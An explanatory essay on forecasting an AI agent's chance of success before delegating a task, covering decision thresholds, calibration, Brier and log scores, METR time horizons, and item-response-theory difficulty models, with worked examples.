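# Predicting Before Delegation Whether an AI Agent Will Succeed on a Specific Task

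## What a forecast of success is and how it is scored

Suppose a software engineer finds a fault in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. She can fix it herself or give the job to an AI agent, a program that works on its own by reading files, running commands and editing code. Before delegating, she wants to know how likely the agent is to succeed. Research on forecasting that probability for a specific agent and task is new and borrows much of its method from educational testing and medical statistics.

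*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, opens with the engineer's case, in which the agent's patch (the proposed change to the code) failed. A language model that had read the problem and the surrounding code estimated a 72% chance of success. While the agent was working, another instance of the model estimated 78%. A reviewer of the finished patch estimated 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs still estimated 85%.

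Here, an agent is a language model together with its scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing both together, so a forecast for a model in one scaffold may not hold for the same model in another. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it succeeds or fails depending on the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation is in the database. Strictly, a forecast of success is a forecast that the agent will pass a particular check, and the check can be poor. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

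A forecast is a probability of success stated before the agent starts. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's output varies between runs. The agent's success rate on a task is the share of repeated runs that succeed, perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another. The best possible forecast would equal the success rate, but the outcome of a run on a 50% task would still be as uncertain as a coin toss.

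Only the engineer's 72% was a forecast in this sense. The model that produced it could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. Such a forecast helps someone decide whether to give the agent the task at all. An estimate made during the work helps them decide whether to stop the run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines this estimate as the probability that the run will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The definition uses the eventual outcome because a long task can be completed in many valid ways, which makes it hard to say whether any single step was correct. A check of the finished result helps someone decide whether to accept it.

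### When delegating pays

How high a forecast must be depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose a finished task is worth 100, a failure that slips through costs 60, running the agent and checking its work costs 10, and a reliable person would do the job for 40. The person yields 100 − 40 = 60. An agent with success chance *p* yields on average

100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) − 10 = 160*p* − 70.

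This exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 130/160, or about 0.81. With these numbers, the engineer should give the task to a person if the forecast is 72%.

The same steps work for any costs. Write *V* for the value of success, *L* for the loss from a failure, *a* for the cost of the agent and *h* for the cost of the person. The agent is the better choice if

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *a*)/(*V* + *L*).

The fraction is the saving from using the agent, divided by the difference in value between a success and a failure. If a failure did no harm beyond the missing result (*L* = 0), the threshold would fall to 0.70. If a failure cost 500, it would rise to 0.95.

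*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts from a payoff of the same form and adds a worker who catches some share of the agent's errors and redoes those tasks. In the worked example, with the cost of checking held at 10, a check that catches half of the failures lowers the threshold to 0.70. A check that catches all of them lowers it to 0.25, at which point a trial attempt may be worth more than any forecast. The paper also shows that the best policy in its model is nearly always all or nothing, so a small change in the agent's ability can flip it. A forecast error therefore changes the decision only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. At the example's original threshold, a person gets a task with a success rate of 0.30 even if the forecast is 0.60, but a forecast of 0.85 for a task with a success rate of 0.78 wrongly sends it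 to the agent.

### Calibration and discrimination

Take twenty tasks, ten of them routine and ten awkward, with one run each and three forecasters.

| | Ten routine tasks | Ten awkward tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 9 | 5 |
| Forecaster A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Forecaster B | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Forecaster C | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so tasks given a 70% chance of success should succeed 70% of the time. A is calibrated, but B is not, because its forecasts average 0.94 and only 14 of the 20 runs succeeded. Discrimination is how well forecasts rank successes above failures, regardless of their absolute level. B discriminates as well as A, since both rank the routine tasks above the awkward ones. C is calibrated, because 70% of the runs succeeded, but it has no discrimination.

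A delegator with the threshold of 0.81 would act differently on each of these forecasts. If she follows A, she gives the ten routine tasks to the agent and the rest to a person, for a total value of 1,340. If she follows C, she never uses the agent and gets 1,200. If she follows B, she delegates all twenty tasks and gets 840, much less than she would get without an agent, even though B's ranking of the tasks is as good as A's.

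*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar real case from medicine, comparing two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The two models had almost identical discrimination, though the one that overstated risk was very slightly better. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the model that overstated risk would select 206.

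Calibration and discrimination have improved at different speeds in AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The agents stated their confidence after finishing, so these results are about final checks and only suggest how well forecasts made beforehand would do.

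Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, provided that someone has kept records of past estimates and outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues took one model's estimates from its reviews of finished patches and adjusted them using a curve fitted to the actual outcomes. The average gap between stated and observed success, measured within groups of similar estimates, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. A rising curve changes the estimates but keeps them in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

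### Four scores

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The twenty runs above contain 14 successes and 6 failures, which makes 84 pairs of one success and one failure. A ranks 45 pairs correctly, ties on 34 and gets 5 wrong, so its AUC is (45 + 17)/84, or 0.74. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every forecast by 100 would leave the AUC of a cancer model unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold for surgery.

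The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If *p* is the forecast probability of success and *y* is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), each run contributes (*p* − *y*)². A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The log score instead uses −ln *p* for a success and −ln(1 − *p*) for a failure. Lower is better on both. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong. A forecast of 0.99 followed by a failure gives a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and both depend on calibration as well as discrimination.

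| | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Value of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.51 | 1,340 |
| Forecaster B | 0.74 | 0.253 | 0.81 | 840 |
| Forecaster C | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.61 | 1,200 |

Rank correlation scores forecasts of a graded quantity, such as a task's difficulty or its success rate over many runs. Its usual form, Spearman's ρ, compares two orderings of the same tasks and ranges from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A forecaster who orders five tasks correctly except for swapping one neighbouring pair gets a ρ of 0.9. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) prefer rank correlation to AUC because AUC can stay high across many agents even when the forecasts contain no knowledge of the task.

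The right score depends on the decision. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend AUC when there is a quota of uncertain size, for instance when the agent has time for only some of the waiting tasks and should get the most promising. A delegator who decides task by task, and who knows how much she gains from a success and loses from a failure, should instead score forecasts by the value of the decisions they lead to at her own threshold. In the worked example, each delegated success gains 30 compared with having the person do the task, and each delegated failure loses 130, so one bad delegation cancels more than four good ones. Few people know their gains and losses that exactly. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, cite clinicians who put the right threshold for ovarian surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. When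 the threshold is this uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which amounts to the average loss over all possible thresholds, or the log score, which gives more weight to the extreme ones.

The Brier score is the most useful single number for delegation, though calibration near the threshold is worth checking separately. A delegator can use AUC to judge whether the forecasts are worth recalibrating. Rank correlation is more useful to people who build test sets and want to order tasks by difficulty.

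### The average as the forecast to beat

A Brier score means little by itself, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the task can still do fairly well. If an agent succeeds on a share *r* of tasks, a forecaster who states *r* every time scores *r*(1 − *r*). Forecaster C did this with *r* = 0.70 and scored clearly better than B.

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested would have scored better by forecasting their average success rate for every task. On 100 hard software tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time. The model's forecasts before the start had a Brier score of 0.33 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of 35% would have scored about 0.23. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.34, against 0.20 for the constant forecast. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% on average but succeeded 22% of the time, and it scored 0.77 against 0.17. The models' AUCs were 0.62, 0.64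 and 0.53, all only slightly above chance (0.50), and with 100 tasks the margin of error on the first runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The constant forecasts have a small advantage because they use the average from the tasks being tested, which a real delegator would have to take from earlier runs, but this does not explain such wide gaps in the scores.

A more recent example is *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark on the value of search for AI agents. Raw forecasts of success scored 0.2374 (lower is better), worse than the 0.2145 from predicting the overall average success rate for every task. Predicting the average for each type of task scored much better, at 0.1836, and a method fitted to past results was only slightly better than that, at 0.1797. On one type of question, where agents succeeded more than 95% of the time, the average for that type beat the fitted method. Anyone with records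 sorted by type of task can therefore already make a respectable forecast, and a more complex method has to improve on it to be worth using.

### What is new about the task

Such records do not always exist. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts the results of coding agents and tests its method under several conditions. Each condition holds out different results, meaning that the predictor is not fitted to them. Three of these conditions correspond to situations that a delegator will meet.

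The mildest case is a new task of a familiar kind. The engineer's team has used the same agent on the same codebase for months, but the agent has not seen today's fault. The natural comparison is the agent's average success rate so far, and the forecaster has to judge whether today's task is harder or easier than usual.

A new agent has no past results, so the baseline forecast for each task is the average success of other agents on it. Ge and colleagues predict well in this setting, but only for new combinations of a model and a scaffold that each appeared in the earlier data paired with others. Their method can't forecast the success of an entirely new model at release.

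The hardest case is a new kind of task, when all the available results come from other kinds. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software repairs, forecasts that combined two sorts of information about each task reached an AUC of 0.76 when the predictor had results from other tasks in the collection, but only 0.67 when all its results came from other collections. A method's accuracy in one of these cases is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy in another.

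### Where the information might lie

Researchers disagree about what evidence a forecast should use. Some use the time a skilled person would need for the task, because they expect longer tasks to be harder for agents too. Others use the past results of many agents on many tasks to estimate one number for the agent's ability and another for the task's difficulty. A third group examines the model itself, either by asking it how confident it is or by reading the activity inside its network as it takes in the task. Others compare candidates instead of estimating an absolute probability. They use a router, a rule that sends each task to whichever model or person seems most likely to do it well for the price.

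## Forecasting from how long the task takes a person

Human working time is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to get. A manager can usually estimate roughly how long a job would take a competent person, even if nobody has done it before. She doesn't need a record of the agent's performance on similar tasks or access to the model's internals. If someone has already measured how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, she only needs to add her time estimate to make a forecast.

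Hours are also a unit that the person delegating already uses, because the threshold for delegating depends on what it would cost to have a person do the task, and that cost depends mostly on working time. An estimate in hours therefore helps set both the forecast and the threshold, while a confidence score from the model supplies only the forecast.

Tasks that take a person longer should be harder for agents too, because they usually have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake and not recover from it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the skill or knowledge for a single step.

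### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured AI ability by how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

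METR first timed skilled professionals it had hired, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time instead.

They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and graded each run as a success or a failure. On tasks that produce a score, they counted a run as a success if its score reached a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

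Finally, they fitted a curve for each agent:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *H* and *b* come from the fit. *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half. The slope *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), which equal (*H*/*t*)^*b*. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by 2^*b*.

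The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The person is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so a delegator should not use the time that a colleague who knows the code well would need.

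### A worked example with GPT-5

METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives both of the numbers needed from METR's evaluation: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and 25 minutes for the length at which GPT-5 succeeds 80% of the time. METR gives the same 50% horizon on its own page. Two points are enough to fix the curve. At 25 minutes the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

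(137/25)^*b* = 4, and *b* = ln 4/ln 5.48 ≈ 0.81.

Suppose the engineer thinks the fault in her authentication service would take a skilled newcomer an hour. Then (60/137)^0.81 is about 0.51, and the forecast is 1/1.51, or 66%. For an eight-hour task, (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8, and the forecast is 1/3.8, or 26%.

With the costs used earlier, she should delegate only if the chance of success is above 0.81, so at 66% she should give the job to a person. GPT-5 passes that threshold on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. (The limit assumes that the costs stay the same. In practice a shorter task is also cheaper to give to a person, which raises the threshold.)

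Her estimate of the time can be fairly rough. If the fault would really take 30 minutes, the forecast should have been 78%, and if it would take two hours, it should have been 53%. Doubling or halving the estimate moves the forecast by about 12 percentage points, because the curve depends on the logarithm of time.

The horizon is a larger source of doubt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes for this measurement of GPT-5. It also gives a new estimate of 214 minutes, based on a revised set of 228 tasks. The table shows the forecasts these figures produce if the slope stays at 0.81.

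| Time for a person | Forecast with *H* = 137 minutes | Range for *H* from 68 to 281 minutes | Forecast with *H* = 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 77–92% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 53–78% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 26–53% | 48% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 17–39% | 34% |

GPT-5 had not changed between the two estimates. The same revision lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random variation between runs.

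METR also moved its tests to different software, which accounts for a smaller part of the change. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new, and METR suspects the old scaffold got slightly better work out of the model. A delegator whose agent uses another scaffold can expect differences at least this large.

### How closely success follows length

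People most often cite an R² of about 0.83 for this method, meaning that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in success between tasks. This relationship is strong, but Kwa and colleagues calculated it using success rates averaged over all their models, with about eight runs each. Much of the difficulty in forecasting one run of one agent comes from variation that this averaging mostly cancels out. A model may fail a task because it lacks knowledge that other models have, and any run may fail through bad luck.

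Length also predicts success better because the tasks range so widely, from one second to 30 hours. Almost any measure of size would separate picking a file from a day of engineering. If a team's jobs all take between one and four hours, length would explain much less of the difference in success between them.

The Brier score measures how much uncertainty remains. If the GPT-5 curve were perfectly calibrated, 66% of runs on one-hour tasks would succeed, but the forecasts for those tasks would still score 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. For four-minute tasks, where the forecast is 95%, the score would be 0.05. Length is therefore most informative far from the horizon. Near the horizon, where the delegator most needs help, the curve gives forecasts close to 50%, even though the agent would nearly always pass or nearly always fail many of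 the tasks there.

### A curve that bends

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption against METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their starting point was a version of the formula that METR had also tried, in which all models share one slope:

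ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The number α measures each model's strength, while β is the same for all models. This simpler version predicted new results better than METR's original on 11 of the 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, so they made it their baseline.

They then replaced log₂ *t* with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several polynomial pieces. They let *f* bend but not turn downwards, and fitted a single *f* for all 26 models. It can be understood as converting human time to difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an agent.

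A straight line gives poor forecasts over this flat stretch. For an agent with a 4-minute horizon, about that of GPT-4, and a slope borrowed from GPT-5 for illustration, METR's formula gives a 64% chance of success on a 2-minute task and 16% on a 30-minute task. If the two tasks are about equally difficult, the true success rates should be much closer together. The flat stretch also makes some gains in horizon easier than others. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

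Their second model keeps the spline but gives each task its own difficulty, which can fall above or below the curve. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one agent on one task to end the same way. If success depended only on task length, the agent's strength and chance, all of an agent's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on features of the task that its length does not capture.

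To test the forecasts, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and split the families into five groups. They fitted each model on four groups and forecast the fifth, so that no test task had a close relative in the data used for fitting. They used four scores:

- the log score
- the Brier score
- the losses from decisions made at thresholds near 50%
- the losses from decisions made at thresholds near 80%

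They calculated each score in three ways, giving more or less weight to large families, which makes 12 measures in all. Both models did better than the baseline on all 12.

The improvement matters less to someone delegating today than this result suggests. Much of the improvement comes from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models in the data, the straight line and the two new forecasting models give nearly the same forecasts. Most comparisons for a single AI model were also too noisy to show a clear difference.

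However, the flat stretch is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Nobody knew in advance that it would be there, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest of METR's 228 tasks. Extending the curve to forecast a two-week job would rely on the untested assumption that the line stays straight.

### Where the older tasks run out

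By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, a tester needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. If the agent passes almost every task, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

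*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the model's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's, the forecast for an eight-hour task is 58%, but anything from 42% to 85% is consistent with that interval. An engineer who needs at least an 81% chance of success to delegate could not rule out either delegating the task or keeping it. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

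Errors in the human times make the forecasts more uncertain for tasks of every length. METR treats the time for each task as exact, though it may come from a handful of attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without this assumption, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would change GPT-5's forecast chance of success on a one-hour task from 66% to 50% or 79%.

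Failed human attempts are a likely source of such an error. Excluding the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in the original study, and METR's averages leave out the failures. The people who failed might have needed much longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Part of this error cancels out if the delegator estimates times the way METR does. If METR's times are too short because they include only the people who succeeded, the published horizons are too short as well. A manager who estimates how long a capable person would take when the job goes well makes the same mistake, so her forecast will be about right. Her forecast will be wrong if she instead estimates the time for an average member of her team, including the days when the job fails.

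The growth of horizons over time is much more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reason Kwa and colleagues had given is that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts the horizons of all models together, which leaves the trend intact. The trend matters to people who study the pace of AI progress, but a delegator needs the level for her particular agent.

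### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and focuses on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

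Horizons have kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The best models' horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The new pace is in line with METR's January estimates of doubling times, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

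If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and if GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, the forecast would be 95% for a one-hour task and 79% for an eight-hour task. The engineer could then delegate the authentication fault with some confidence. Her threshold of 0.81 would allow tasks of up to about six and a half hours, compared with 23 minutes for GPT-5. These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed slope, because most tasks anyone would want to delegate are well below the horizon, where the slope determines how quickly success approaches certainty as tasks get shorter.

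Such rapid growth also makes published horizons go out of date quickly. METR does not measure every model, and its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. As a stopgap, a delegator can estimate a missing horizon from the trend. For a leading model released 3.6 months after one that METR has measured, the estimate is double the measured horizon. At GPT-5's slope, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so a forecast of 66% would become 78%. But the trend describes the best models at each date, so it would overstate the horizon of a cheaper or smaller model.

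The results were much weaker on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

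A likely explanation is how developers train the models. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for each success. This training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

This limits which tasks a delegator can put into the formula. The horizon of a working week applies to tasks with a clear test of success, such as fixing a reproducible fault with a set of automated tests to check the result. If an engineer instead wants an agent to decide which parts of the authentication service to redesign, she can't infer much about its chances from the fact that a person would need a day. An agent can fail at a short task of this kind even if it regularly completes much longer ones that a program can check.

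## Forecasting from estimated ability and difficulty

METR's curve gives every one-hour task the same forecast. But the engineer's bug might take an hour because she has to trace it patiently through ordinary code, or because it depends on an obscure interaction between two libraries. An agent could solve the first kind of bug routinely and almost never solve the second. If many agents have already tried a task, their results show how hard it is for agents, regardless of how long it takes a person. These results are also easier to get than human times, because benchmark maintainers often publish which agents solved which tasks.

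A task's raw success rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because the rate also depends on which agents tried it. A task that 60% of strong agents solved may be harder than one that 40% of weak agents solved. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

### The Rasch model

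The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each agent one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, β. The chance of success depends only on the difference:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − β)).

An agent with ability 1 has an 82% chance of success on a task of difficulty −0.5, where ability minus difficulty is 1.5, and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2, where it is −1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7. The engineer's threshold of 0.81 therefore means delegating when the agent's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by about 1.5 or more.

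The Rasch model can compare the difficulty of two tasks without knowing the agents' abilities. Suppose many agents have tried tasks A and B, and 12 solved only A while 4 solved only B. In the model, an agent's chance of solving only A, divided by its chance of solving only B, is *e*^(β_B − β_A). The agent's ability cancels out, so this ratio is the same for strong and weak agents. The ratio here is 3, so B is harder than A by about ln 3, or 1.1. Agents that solved both tasks or neither don't affect this comparison.

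With hundreds of tasks, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most probable. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would not change the forecasts, so the researcher has to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 recent agents, each run four times on each of 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent receives a code repository and a description of the likely threats, and must find and repair weaknesses without being told what or where they are. For a task of median difficulty, the Rasch model predicts a 77% chance of success for the four strongest agents (built on Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for a middle group of two and 42% for the other five. The top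 and bottom groups differ by about 1.5 units of log-odds, so on a harder task where the bottom group has only a 20% chance, the top group has about a 54% chance. The researchers estimate that even the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of success on 66 of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78).

The strongest agent in CWE-bench varied with the programming language, which a single ability number per agent cannot capture. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate on C and C++ code, and Muse Wonder had the highest on Go. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is luck, since there were only four runs, but a larger study suggests that the differences are partly real. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted Rasch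 models to the answers of 172 language models on 22 sets of questions. On held-out answers, one ability per model gave an AUC of 0.83, and a separate ability for each set of questions raised it to 0.87. For a forecast on a Go project, an ability estimated from Go tasks is therefore preferable, if there are enough of them.

### A slope for each task

The Rasch model assumes that extra ability helps equally on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a slope *a* as well as a difficulty:

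*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*a*(θ − β)).

On a task of difficulty 0 with *a* = 2, an agent with ability 1 has an 88% chance of success and an agent with ability −1 has a 12% chance, so the task separates them sharply. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%. A low slope may mean that success depends on luck or on knowledge that has little to do with general ability. Testing specialists call *a* the discrimination parameter. It describes one task, whereas the discrimination that AUC measures describes a set of forecasts.

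A three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, which would be 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. Truong and colleagues tried both extensions, and neither predicted held-out answers better than the Rasch model. They suspect that 172 models are too few to estimate the extra parameters well. Most collections of agent results are even smaller, so the Rasch model is a sensible default.

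### Learned difficulty and human time

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used the two-parameter model to check how closely difficulty for AI follows human working time. They combined METR's results on its original 170 tasks with results from several other benchmarks, estimated each task's difficulty, and plotted the difficulties of METR's tasks against the human times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to a task that takes a person 2.26 times as long, so an eight-hour task is about 2.5 units harder than a one-hour task.

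They then used the line to infer human times for tasks outside METR's set. On Cybench, a set of security competition problems, 92% of the inferred times fell between half and double the recorded human time, but the R² within this narrower collection was only 0.45. Asking a language model for the human time worked worse. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put the Cybench problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they take, and their estimates for software repairs spanned too narrow a range. A delegator who puts a model's estimate of human time into METR's formula should expect similar errors.

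Liu and colleagues use results to estimate how long tasks take humans, whereas a delegator needs to predict the result from the human time. The line relating difficulty to human time can also be used in this direction. It converts an estimate of the hours a person would need into a rough difficulty on the same scale as the agent's ability, though this difficulty estimate is only as good as the line.

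### Tasks nobody has tried

Plain IRT can't estimate a new task's difficulty, because it relies entirely on agents' results on that task. The engineer's fault has no results yet, so the best available guess is the average difficulty of other tasks, and every new task gets the same forecast. Even a few results may not be enough. On 20 of the CWE-bench tasks, every agent failed, and such results alone can't show whether a task is slightly or vastly too hard. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench problems that no model had solved.

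Truong and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. They feed the question to a small language model and take the question's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model uses to represent the text. A linear formula, fitted on questions whose difficulty has been estimated from results, turns these numbers into a predicted difficulty. Forecasts based on predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as those based on difficulties estimated from results.

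The data came from tests in which a model answers a question and stops, so the text of the question contains the whole task. But a report of a software fault may be only two lines long, and the hard part may be hidden somewhere in the code.

### Predicting difficulty for coding agents

Ge and colleagues adapted this approach to agents with a four-step method, using published results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 checked repair tasks from open-source Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks of the same type. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at the command line. In GSO, an agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved.

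1. Fit a Rasch model to the results, which gives an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task that agents have tried.
2. Describe each task in numbers. One description is an embedding of the task and its solution. The other is a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 grades 12 of them from the task's documents, such as how complex the debugging will be, how much specialized knowledge the task needs and whether the description hints at the solution. GPT-5.4 explores the code and grades the other three, including the size of the codebase.
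3. Fit a formula that predicts difficulty from the description.
4. For a new task, compute the predicted difficulty and put it into the Rasch formula with the agent's ability.

The formula in step 3 comes from ridge regression. If *f*_j is the list of numbers describing task *j*, the method chooses weights *w* and a constant *c* to minimize

Σ(β_j − *w*·*f*_j − *c*)² + λ‖*w*‖².

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and the researchers choose its strength, λ, by testing on tasks left out of the fit. An embedding contains thousands of numbers and a benchmark only a few hundred tasks, so without the penalty the formula could match the known difficulties perfectly by fitting coincidental patterns, then fail to predict the difficulty of new tasks.

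Suppose the fitted formula for difficulty is −3 + 0.6 × (debugging complexity) + 0.5 × (how much of the codebase is involved), with both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and the weights invented for this example. If the fault is rated 4 and 3, its predicted difficulty is 0.9. An agent with ability 2 exceeds that by 1.1, which gives it a 75% chance of success, so the engineer should still give the job to a person.

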